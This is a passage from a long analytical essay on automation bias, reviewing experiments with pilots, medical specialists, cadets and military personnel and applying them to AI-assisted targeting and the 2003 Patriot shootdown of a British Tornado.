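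Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. During the flight they set off a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting the engine down at once might have been a defensible policy, since delay is dangerous if an engine is on fire, but it contradicted the pilots' own stated judgment.

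Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied imperfect advice in a simulated targeting task. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave the same task to 100 young adults, selected as two groups of 50 with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. Each round showed a map with three enemy units, and the participant had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous one and an artillery unit to engage it. A computer suggested a pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances needed to check it. They did 50 rounds alone, then 50 with advice that was always right, then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time.

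| Share of correct decisions | Low-activity variants | High-activity variants |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Advice always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Advice right 80% of the time: rounds with right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Advice right 80% of the time: rounds with wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic result needs repeating with more people. The small effect of the wrong advice matters more here. Averaged over the two groups, people were only about two points less accurate with wrong advice than when they worked alone. The real harm was probably somewhat larger, because they had practised for longer by the time they received that advice. But they resisted it far better than the students in the flight simulator had, perhaps because they had only one task and had to look at the map to do it.

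The two groups used the information button equally rarely when the imperfect computer was right, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group used it more than twice as often as the other group. At least some of these people must have noticed that a wrong suggestion looked odd before they checked it. The argument that operators confirm too readily depends on wrong recommendations looking much like right ones. On this simple map they apparently didn't, since an artillery unit that is too far away is easier to spot than a decoy rocket launcher.

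### How correct advice weakens checking

Hardly anyone in the targeting experiment pressed the information button during the 50 rounds in which the advice was always right. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviews a finding that fits this result: people make more errors of omission and commission with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. People using consistently accurate automation check repeatedly without finding the occasional mistake that would remind them why they check.

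Losing interest after such a run need not be lazy. Suppose the analyst in the truck example starts with no idea how accurate the system is, so that every error rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, and then learns the truth about each recommendation. After *n* correct recommendations in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), so the odds are

1/(*n* + 1)

For a truck that will probably stay where it is, checking is worthwhile only if the odds of an error exceed 0.06. After 16 correct recommendations the odds are 1/17, or 0.059, so the analyst stops checking. But a system that is wrong one time in ten, and therefore worth checking, has a 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%, chance of getting its first 16 recommendations right. Nearly one in five analysts using such a system would stop checking too early, even though they reasoned correctly from the results they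 had seen. A run of 16 recommendations that all appear correct is even more likely if the analyst's checks miss half of the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A wrong suggestion can therefore lead experts to make errors they would probably not make with a correct one, even when nearly a third of the later suggestions are wrong. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions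 first, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from them.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that less accurate automation can lead people to disregard advice they should have taken. An armed force that improves its software should expect fewer wrong recommendations, but also expect its operators to catch a smaller share of them. The number of errors that get through could rise or fall. For example, if the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share that operators catch falls from 50% to 10%, the errors that get through fall from 50 to 18 per 1,000 recommendations.

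### The pathology experiment

Experiments on time pressure have mostly used students, but a recent one used medical specialists. Pathologists often estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only above a certain share. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results. Working alone, 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, made this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and estimated too high or too low on the rest.

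Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one common test requires at least 25%. The 28 specialists made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these, the specialist had first been on the opposite side of 25% from the AI and then switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias.

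That 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many for which the AI was right, so it does not measure how often specialists follow wrong advice. The students in the flight simulator followed nearly two thirds of the wrong instructions, but their rate would be only about 4% if counted the same way (3.92 such errors in 100 events). A low percentage of this kind may therefore mean only that the machine is seldom wrong.

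Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Estimating tumour cells is difficult, and a specialist who looks at the same image two weeks later may well give a different answer. The experiment had no control group that judged the images twice without help, so it did not measure how often this happens.

The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But among the 67 switches, it did slightly more harm than good. Advice can make people's estimates more accurate on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of the threshold that determines what happens next.

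The AI misled the specialists equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that their estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. The paper does not test this difference for statistical significance. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6.2 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

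The evidence that hurried specialists leaned more on the AI is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

distance moved from first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still remaining to the AI's estimate)

A score of 0 means the specialist ignored the AI, and 1 means the specialist adopted its figure. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

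Reliance can rise while the number of misled specialists stays the same. Suppose the true share is 15%, a specialist working alone estimates 20%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. With plenty of time, the specialist moves halfway toward the AI's estimate, to 30%. In a hurry, the specialist moves further, to 34%. Both answers are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one reversal, but the error grows from 15 points to 19.

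*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same 28 specialists to study a different danger: the AI repeating a mistake the human has already made. Specialists gave the AI's wrong estimate more weight when it was close to their own wrong estimate than when it was far from it. Under the countdown this link weakened, even though overall reliance on the AI rose. The analysis kept only cases in which the final answer was also wrong, so it may exaggerate the effect. But it points to errors that the 7% leaves out, because that figure counts only cases in which a specialist gave up a correct judgement.

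### Why the findings on time pressure conflict

Some researchers have found that people rely more on automation when time is short, and others that they rely less. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated detector. Those with less time depended on the detector more, which improved results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and Keller reported in another 2009 paper that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people matched or beat it. A follow-up experiment, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, suggests that hurrying people helps only when the target is hard to find.

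Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays. Less time never improved overall performance, and people working with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can rely less on a system when time is short.

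Two experiments with simulated military tasks add to the mixed evidence. Boussemart and colleagues gave 16 people, most of them from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities with ninety seconds left. The odds of using the automated planner were twice as high in that session, but performance did not change significantly. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people manage uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. According to Salat's summary of the experiment, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and they caught fewer of its errors when they had 12.

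| Experiment | Time available | Reliance when time was short | Results when time was short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | More or less time to evaluate advice | Higher | Better with a reliable aid, worse with an unreliable one |
| Rieger and Manzey | 9 or 4.5 seconds | Lower, as Rosbach and colleagues read it | Worse if advice came first; no drop if it came after the person's own inspection |
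| Boussemart and colleagues | Five minutes, with or without new orders near the end | More calls to the planner | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | Fewer wrong recommendations rejected | Less accurate use of advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or a ten-second countdown | Higher | As many misled specialists, with larger errors |

Part of the conflict is about results, and the accuracy of the aid explains much of that. Let *r* be the share of cases in which a person simply follows the aid, *a* the aid's accuracy and *h* the person's own. If the person follows the aid as often when it is wrong as when it is right, then

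overall accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

Suppose a hurried person working alone is right 70% of the time, and haste raises *r*, the share of decisions on which they follow the aid instead of their own judgment, from 0.5 to 0.8. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 82.5% to 90%. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, it falls from 65% to 62%. Because relying more on the aid can raise or lower accuracy, a study that reports only accuracy can't show whether haste made people rely on it more.

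Whether people see the advice or the material first may also matter. When Rieger and Manzey showed the advice first, less time lowered accuracy with or without the aid. When people inspected the luggage first, less time lowered accuracy only for those without an aid, apparently because a first look gave the others something to weigh the advice against. The pathologists had also judged the images before seeing the advice, but two weeks earlier, and the AI's figure was already beside the image when they looked again. The countdown might have increased their reliance less if they had committed to an answer just before seeing the figure. Order can't explain all the disagreement about reliance, though, since people in Rieger and Manzey's first experiment also saw the advice first.

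Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their countdown did not fully imitate hospital work, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. Hospital specialists have a reason to skip checks, because each skipped check leaves more time for the other samples. In the experiment, finishing one image early gave specialists no extra time for the next. The countdown was also fairly lenient, since specialists could still submit an answer after the ten seconds had passed, although the screen blurred the image after seven and a half. A heavy caseload might therefore produce more wrong confirmations than the experiment did.

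That is plausible, but the evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to mental load, and found it even among people doing a single task if the answer was hard to verify. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how many errors people made by relying on prescribing software. None of the time-pressure experiments here gave experts a long queue and let them decide how much time to spend on each case.

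Severe pressure may stop people from using automation, because asking for advice and reading it take time. Several participants in Boussemart and colleagues' study said afterwards that they should have used the planner when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use an algorithm they didn't know. The best performer under time pressure let the planner produce a solution and then changed a pair of missile assignments by hand. So reliance might rise with moderate pressure and fall again when people feel overwhelmed, though no single experiment here tested enough time limits to show this pattern.

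### What carries over to combat

The basic finding probably carries over to targeting analysts, since pilots, radiologists and pathologists have all followed wrong advice in their own fields. Experience gives some protection, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI and the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. But it can also lead people to reject good advice. The effect of long runs of correct advice should also occur in soldiers, because it depends only on operators learning from what the system has done before, which soldiers do as much as students.

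The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to combat, because they depend on how often the machine errs, how easy its errors are to see and what else the person has to do. Applying Skitka's 65% to a targeting cell would mean assuming that its analysts have the equivalent of infallible gauges and a joystick task to do at the same time.

Rosbach and colleagues found larger errors under time pressure, but this finding also doesn't apply directly to confirming a strike. A pathologist can move part of the way towards an AI's estimate, whereas an analyst either confirms a strike or doesn't. The finding applies better to the estimates that feed into a strike decision, such as how many civilians are in a building. If the software estimates two and the analyst thinks ten, a hurried analyst may settle on four instead of six, and the expected deaths may then fall within the number that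 the commander is willing to accept.

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and critics might expect people to check more carefully when they are. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* offers some support for this. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and could verify the automated advice with a calculator, for a financial penalty. When more money depended on a decision, they verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. This result follows from the rule for checking if the penalty for a check stays the same while the loss from an error grows. In combat, however, the harm from delay can grow too, because a real launcher may kill people while the analyst checks. If every loss in the rule grows tenfold, the threshold for checking doesn't change.

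Most of these experiments resemble approval by consent, because the person had to press a button or enter an answer. They reveal little about approval by veto. Their time limits, however, are closer to those of a Patriot crew, which works by veto, than to those of an analyst with a list of buildings to review before morning. The participants also had no commander waiting for an answer and no comrades under fire. Experiments with cadets and soldiers can reproduce those pressures somewhat more closely.

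## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

The few researchers who have tested military personnel have mostly found less automation bias than critics of AI targeting expect. In the largest study, Israeli personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a person than when it came from a machine. In another, American cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as young civilians did. These results are evidence against the claim that operators confirm too readily, but participants in these experiments faced no real consequences for taking time over a recommendation.

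### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The cadet experiment grew out of an earlier survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right.

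In each of the ten test rounds that followed, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their first answer or switch. The screen described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong under either description.

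Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn examined how this varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance. But a switch could correct an error as well as cause one, so these figures measure how open people were to advice rather than whether they relied on it too much.

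In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future United States Army officers. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offered a tiny bonus in course marks for completing the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues thought officers might rely on AI too much because they must decide quickly and lack technical knowledge of it, but that military education might also teach them to use it with care. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. They also paid more attention to how the adviser was described, switching nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Commanders would want operators to make that distinction,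 but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to identify it. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A second analysis covered only the 870 rounds with wrong AI advice and complete data, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and views of AI. The predicted rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

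Both pairs of figures are correct. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The second pair is the relevant one here because it shows how often people accept a wrong recommendation. The first pair, like the pathologists' 7%, also depends on how often the machine errs.

Even the second pair understates how persuasive the AI was. Each aircraft was either friendly or enemy, so wrong advice contradicted only participants whose first answer was right; the rest already agreed with the AI. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, dividing the second pair by these shares gives how often each group gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed.

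| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant was right at first (estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The time limit probably made first answers less accurate than they would be in practice. If so, the cadets' true figure in the last row is somewhat higher.

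On the same assumption, and if nobody who agreed with the AI then changed their mind, cadets would accept about 31 of 100 wrong recommendations and civilians about 66. The cadets would already have made the same mistake in 23 of those cases and would switch to the wrong answer in about eight. Most of the errors they accepted would therefore come from their own difficulty in identifying aircraft, so better training in identification might prevent more errors than training in scepticism about AI.

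The civilians' practice score also complicates the comparison, because it was barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Suppose participants believed that an extensively tested AI was right 90% of the time, and that its mistakes were unrelated to their own. When a cadet who is right 77% of the time disagrees with such an AI, the chance that the AI is the one in the right is

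(0.90 × 0.23) ÷ (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) = 0.73

For a civilian who is right 52% of the time, the probability that the AI is right when the two disagree is 0.89. Given those beliefs, both groups should have switched whenever a well-tested AI contradicted them. The AI was actually no better than a coin toss, but the participants had no way of knowing that. By this standard, those who followed wrong advice made a sensible decision with a bad result, and calling it automation bias is too harsh.

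Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at the task, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully correct for this, since five pictures are a rough measure of skill. They all attended one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier. Cadets may also have concentrated harder because the request came from their course director, while the civilians were answering a pollster. Once the analysis separated cadets from civilians, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference.

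The cadets' rate is also based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%. That interval is still entirely below the civilians' range of 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference between the groups is more certain than its cause.

### The 45% who rejected correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The figures do not support that conclusion, because they seem to count as a rejection every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. That would include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right and agreed with the AI.

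Since the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with right advice. If cadets got 77 of every 100 such aircraft right at the first attempt, at most 23 of the 100 rounds could have involved a real rejection. The rest of the apparent aversion was agreement with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A measure of aversion would count only the rounds in which right advice contradicted a wrong first answer. The experiment is good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but provides little evidence of how often they refuse good advice.

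### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from Israel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants made simulated targeting decisions using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

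According to the summary in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve strikes when relying on human intelligence officers than when relying on a decision-support system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, this detail consisted of three pieces of source data added to each scenario in the second experiment.

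The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay give the direction of the difference but not its size. The size matters because people can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague and still not be sceptical enough of either. If, for example, participants approved 95% of strikes based on human intelligence and 90% of those based on the machine's, a study with 2,015 people could easily detect the gap, and it would count as algorithm aversion. Yet operators would still be confirming nine machine recommendations out of ten.

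The gap may be larger at high collateral damage because people are more reluctant to let a machine decide when more lives are at stake, but a small difference in expected accuracy could produce the same pattern. Suppose that destroying a real target is worth 100 units, and that a participant thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the machine's 85%. The expected benefit of the strike is then 90 units with human intelligence and 85 with the machine's. The participant would approve both strikes if the expected harm to civilians were 10 units, but only the strike based on human intelligence if it were 87. The participant's view of the machine's accuracy is the same in both cases, but it affects the decision only when the expected harm is close to the expected benefit.

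Such a participant is averse in the strict sense only if the machine is as accurate as the human analysts. Soldiers who have good reason to think a new system slightly less reliable are being careful. This distinction makes little difference to the argument that operators confirm too readily. Whether the participants disliked machines or doubted them, they did not treat the machine's output as more authoritative than a person's, although critics of these systems often assume they would.

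According to the same reader's comment, approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. An operator who wants revenge may give civilian harm too little weight, and teaching them about automation bias would not correct this.

Another reader wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them. They may well have been more careful than usual, but that would lower approval of all strikes. Being studied could explain the gap only if participants thought that approving a machine's target would look worse than approving a colleague's. Some may have thought so, because Israel's AI targeting systems had drawn a great deal of public criticism by the time of publication.

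### Trainee gunners in Australia

Working with the Australian Defence Force Academy, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded what 81 trainee officers did in a simulation, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played a gunner operating a weapon by remote control to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about twenty seconds. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person walked past carrying a gun or a phone. The trainees were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. To shoot, they moved a crosshair over the person and clicked.

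In some clips, boxes and labels appeared around people and objects, imitating the output of recognition software. The labels were correct in some of these clips and wrong in others. Dobos and colleagues found that neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision.

In the sharper version of the cabin clips, trainees made the right decision an estimated 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. These estimates come from treating the published coefficients as an ordinary logistic model and averaging over clothing and labels. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had paid attention to it, so ignoring a machine can lead to innocent deaths, as obeying one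 can.

The experiment had only 81 trainees, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error on the labels' effect, the same model is consistent with trainees making the right decision anywhere from about 22% to 38% of the time when the person carried a camera and the label was correct. The result rules out that trainees simply followed the labels, but the labels may still have influenced them somewhat.

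Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees discounted the labels because they had been warned that the labels could be wrong, or because people prefer to rely on what they see themselves. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Skitka gave students in a flight simulator a similar warning and they still followed nearly two thirds of the wrong instructions. The trainees' view of the scene probably mattered more. They were already looking at the person when the label appeared, while Skitka's students had to look away from another task to check a gauge. An analyst who receives a list of buildings may be unable to see the people inside, and would then be in a position more like the students'.

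The labels also differed from the recommendations that most of the argument is about, because they described what was in the picture and left the gunner to decide whether to shoot. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report the opposite result for advice on the decision itself: people who had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty trusted a robot's recommendations too much.

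### What senior officers say about trusting AI

The most senior participants were officers at the United States Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged 36 to 55. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed them in October 2023 about AI in a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of an imaginary AI-enabled military technology. The survey used a conjoint design, which randomly varied nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, casualties and regulation, to find out which ones the officers cared about.

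On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Trust averaged 0.68 for intelligence collection and 0.66 for protecting forces, both significantly higher than for strikes. The officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it. Lushenko concludes that these results contradict scholars' claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

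On average, the officers trusted the most precise systems more than the moderately precise ones, but by less than half a point on a five-point scale. Even for the moderately precise systems, average trust was above the midpoint.

More basically, stated trust may not predict what people do. In the aircraft experiment, cadets were more likely than civilians to call AI dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than people. But after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for whether participants were cadets or civilians, opinions of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Similarly, the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine on a false fire warning said afterwards that such a warning was not enough to justify doing so. A survey can't establish whether Lushenko's officers would be as cautious in practice as they are in their answers.

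### How far this counts against the argument

The argument that operators confirm too readily is about people who are short of time, have used a system long enough to expect it to be right, and answer to a commander. The experiments largely did not reproduce these conditions.

| Study | Did delay have a cost? | Could participants get used to the system? | Did they judge first? | Did halting have consequences for them? |
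|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | No, the clock applied to the first identification | Hardly: four or five AI recommendations each, about half of them wrong | Yes | No |
| *Black Box Warfare* | No real cost | Not within simulated scenarios | No, they received the intelligence ready-made | No |
| Dobos and colleagues | Only to imaginary colleagues | Hardly: 12 short clips | No, the label appeared with the scene | No |
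| Lushenko | No, they rated descriptions | No | No | No |

The cadet experiment most resembles combat in its time pressure, but that pressure came too early to test the argument. Cadets had to hurry when they identified the aircraft, before they saw any advice. Rejecting the advice then took no longer than accepting it, and no enemy aircraft got closer while they thought. For a targeting analyst, rejecting or holding a recommendation usually creates more work than confirming it. The cadets' low error rate shows how operators behave when halting adds no work or danger, so it can't show whether they would halt when it does.

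The cadets also had no time to become complacent. Laboratory studies suggest that people check less after a long run of correct advice, but the cadets, like analysts new to a system, saw only a handful of recommendations and never learned whether these were right. Some of the Israeli personnel may have had experience of similar systems, but the experiments could not recreate months of daily use.

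Answering before they saw the AI's recommendation probably also protected the cadets from agreeing with it too readily. They were shown their first answer again when asked for a final decision. An analyst working through a machine's list of targets, by contrast, sees the machine's answer first. Looking at the image before seeing the machine's advice also helped people who inspected luggage X-rays under time pressure, so the cadets' result may not apply to a targeting cell where analysts see the recommendation immediately.

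The lack of real consequences could distort the results in either direction. Participants didn't risk a reprimand for slowing down an operation, which made it easier to reject a recommendation. They also didn't risk killing civilians, and some people may approve an imaginary strike that they would refuse to order in reality. None of the studies shows which effect is larger.

The experiments are still relevant despite these gaps. If soldiers had a general tendency to defer to machines, it should have appeared even when halting carried no penalty, but it mostly did not. The cadets gave up some correct answers, but far fewer than the civilians did, and the Israeli personnel leaned against deferring. So if operators in the field do confirm too readily, the likelier causes are the ones the experiments left out: the consequences of delay, long familiarity with the system, and pressure from superiors.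 Kahn and colleagues also note that standard procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior officers, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this in experiments on whole teams.

Shereshevsky complains, fairly, that scholars often assert automation bias in targeting without any data, while overlooking the evidence that people distrust machines when the stakes are high. Many of the writers who call the operator's approval a rubber stamp rely on studies of pilots and doctors, or on reasoning alone. Shereshevsky warns that repeating the claim could turn it into conventional wisdom before anybody has tested it properly. But no experiment has shown that soldiers remain sceptical when checking has a downside for them, either. Shereshevsky describes *Black Box Warfare* as "a single study with clear limitations" and calls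 for research on what conditions make people rely on AI more or less.

Shereshevsky is more concerned about the number of targets AI can generate, which would be a problem even if every operator were sceptical. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If operators approved 90% of the human list and only half of the AI list, they would authorise 90 strikes from the first and more than 9,000 from the second. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. A force whose operators distrust the AI system may therefore still destroy far more than it could without one.

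## Accident inquiries: air defence and early warning

People can get hurt if an air-defence crew decides too slowly, a danger that was absent from the experiments with soldiers. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators reconstruct what it saw and did, sometimes second by second. The argument that operators confirm too readily fits two shootdowns by American Patriot batteries in 2003 fairly well. It is a poor fit for the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, because the ship's crew erred by disregarding what their system displayed.

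### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

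The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by flight profile, and its criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used, although equipment without power would not have answered it either.

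The crew could check very little because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The best check available was to wait, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, according to the British board of inquiry.

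It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The British board found that they had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the symbol's first appearance and the last point at which an interceptor could still work. With a minute, the crew could have watched the track for thirty seconds and still fired, but with less than ten seconds they could hardly have waited at all.

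The sources also disagree about which mode the Patriot batteries were in. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the launch. The British summary says the battery was operating autonomously, but it uses the word to mean cut off from headquarters. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a misidentified target in semi-automatic mode, but Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, implies that the batteries were already in automatic mode when the Tornado was lost. The mode matters because an operator's hesitation would probably have saved the aircraft in semi-automatic mode, but not in automatic mode.

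United States Central Command found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted those rules among the causes, which is compatible with the American finding because the crew could have correctly followed flawed rules.

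The British board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Hawley quotes similar criticism from the army's own classified inquiry, which found that training relied on "rote drills". Prewar tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem, and operators were not warned about it in training.

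The Patriot crews had been taught that their system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Given that belief, firing was reasonable, because waiting seemed to risk their own lives for no benefit. The fault lay mostly with the organisation that had taught them this. The crews therefore differed in an important way from the operators in the argument about confirming too readily, who know that the system makes mistakes.

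The belief was dangerous because the system's success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that its anti-radiation missile classification could be trusted. American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks during the invasion, and two of these were friendly aircraft. The system had classified ten of the 11 as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real. It had classified only one as an anti-radiation missile, and that was the Tornado.

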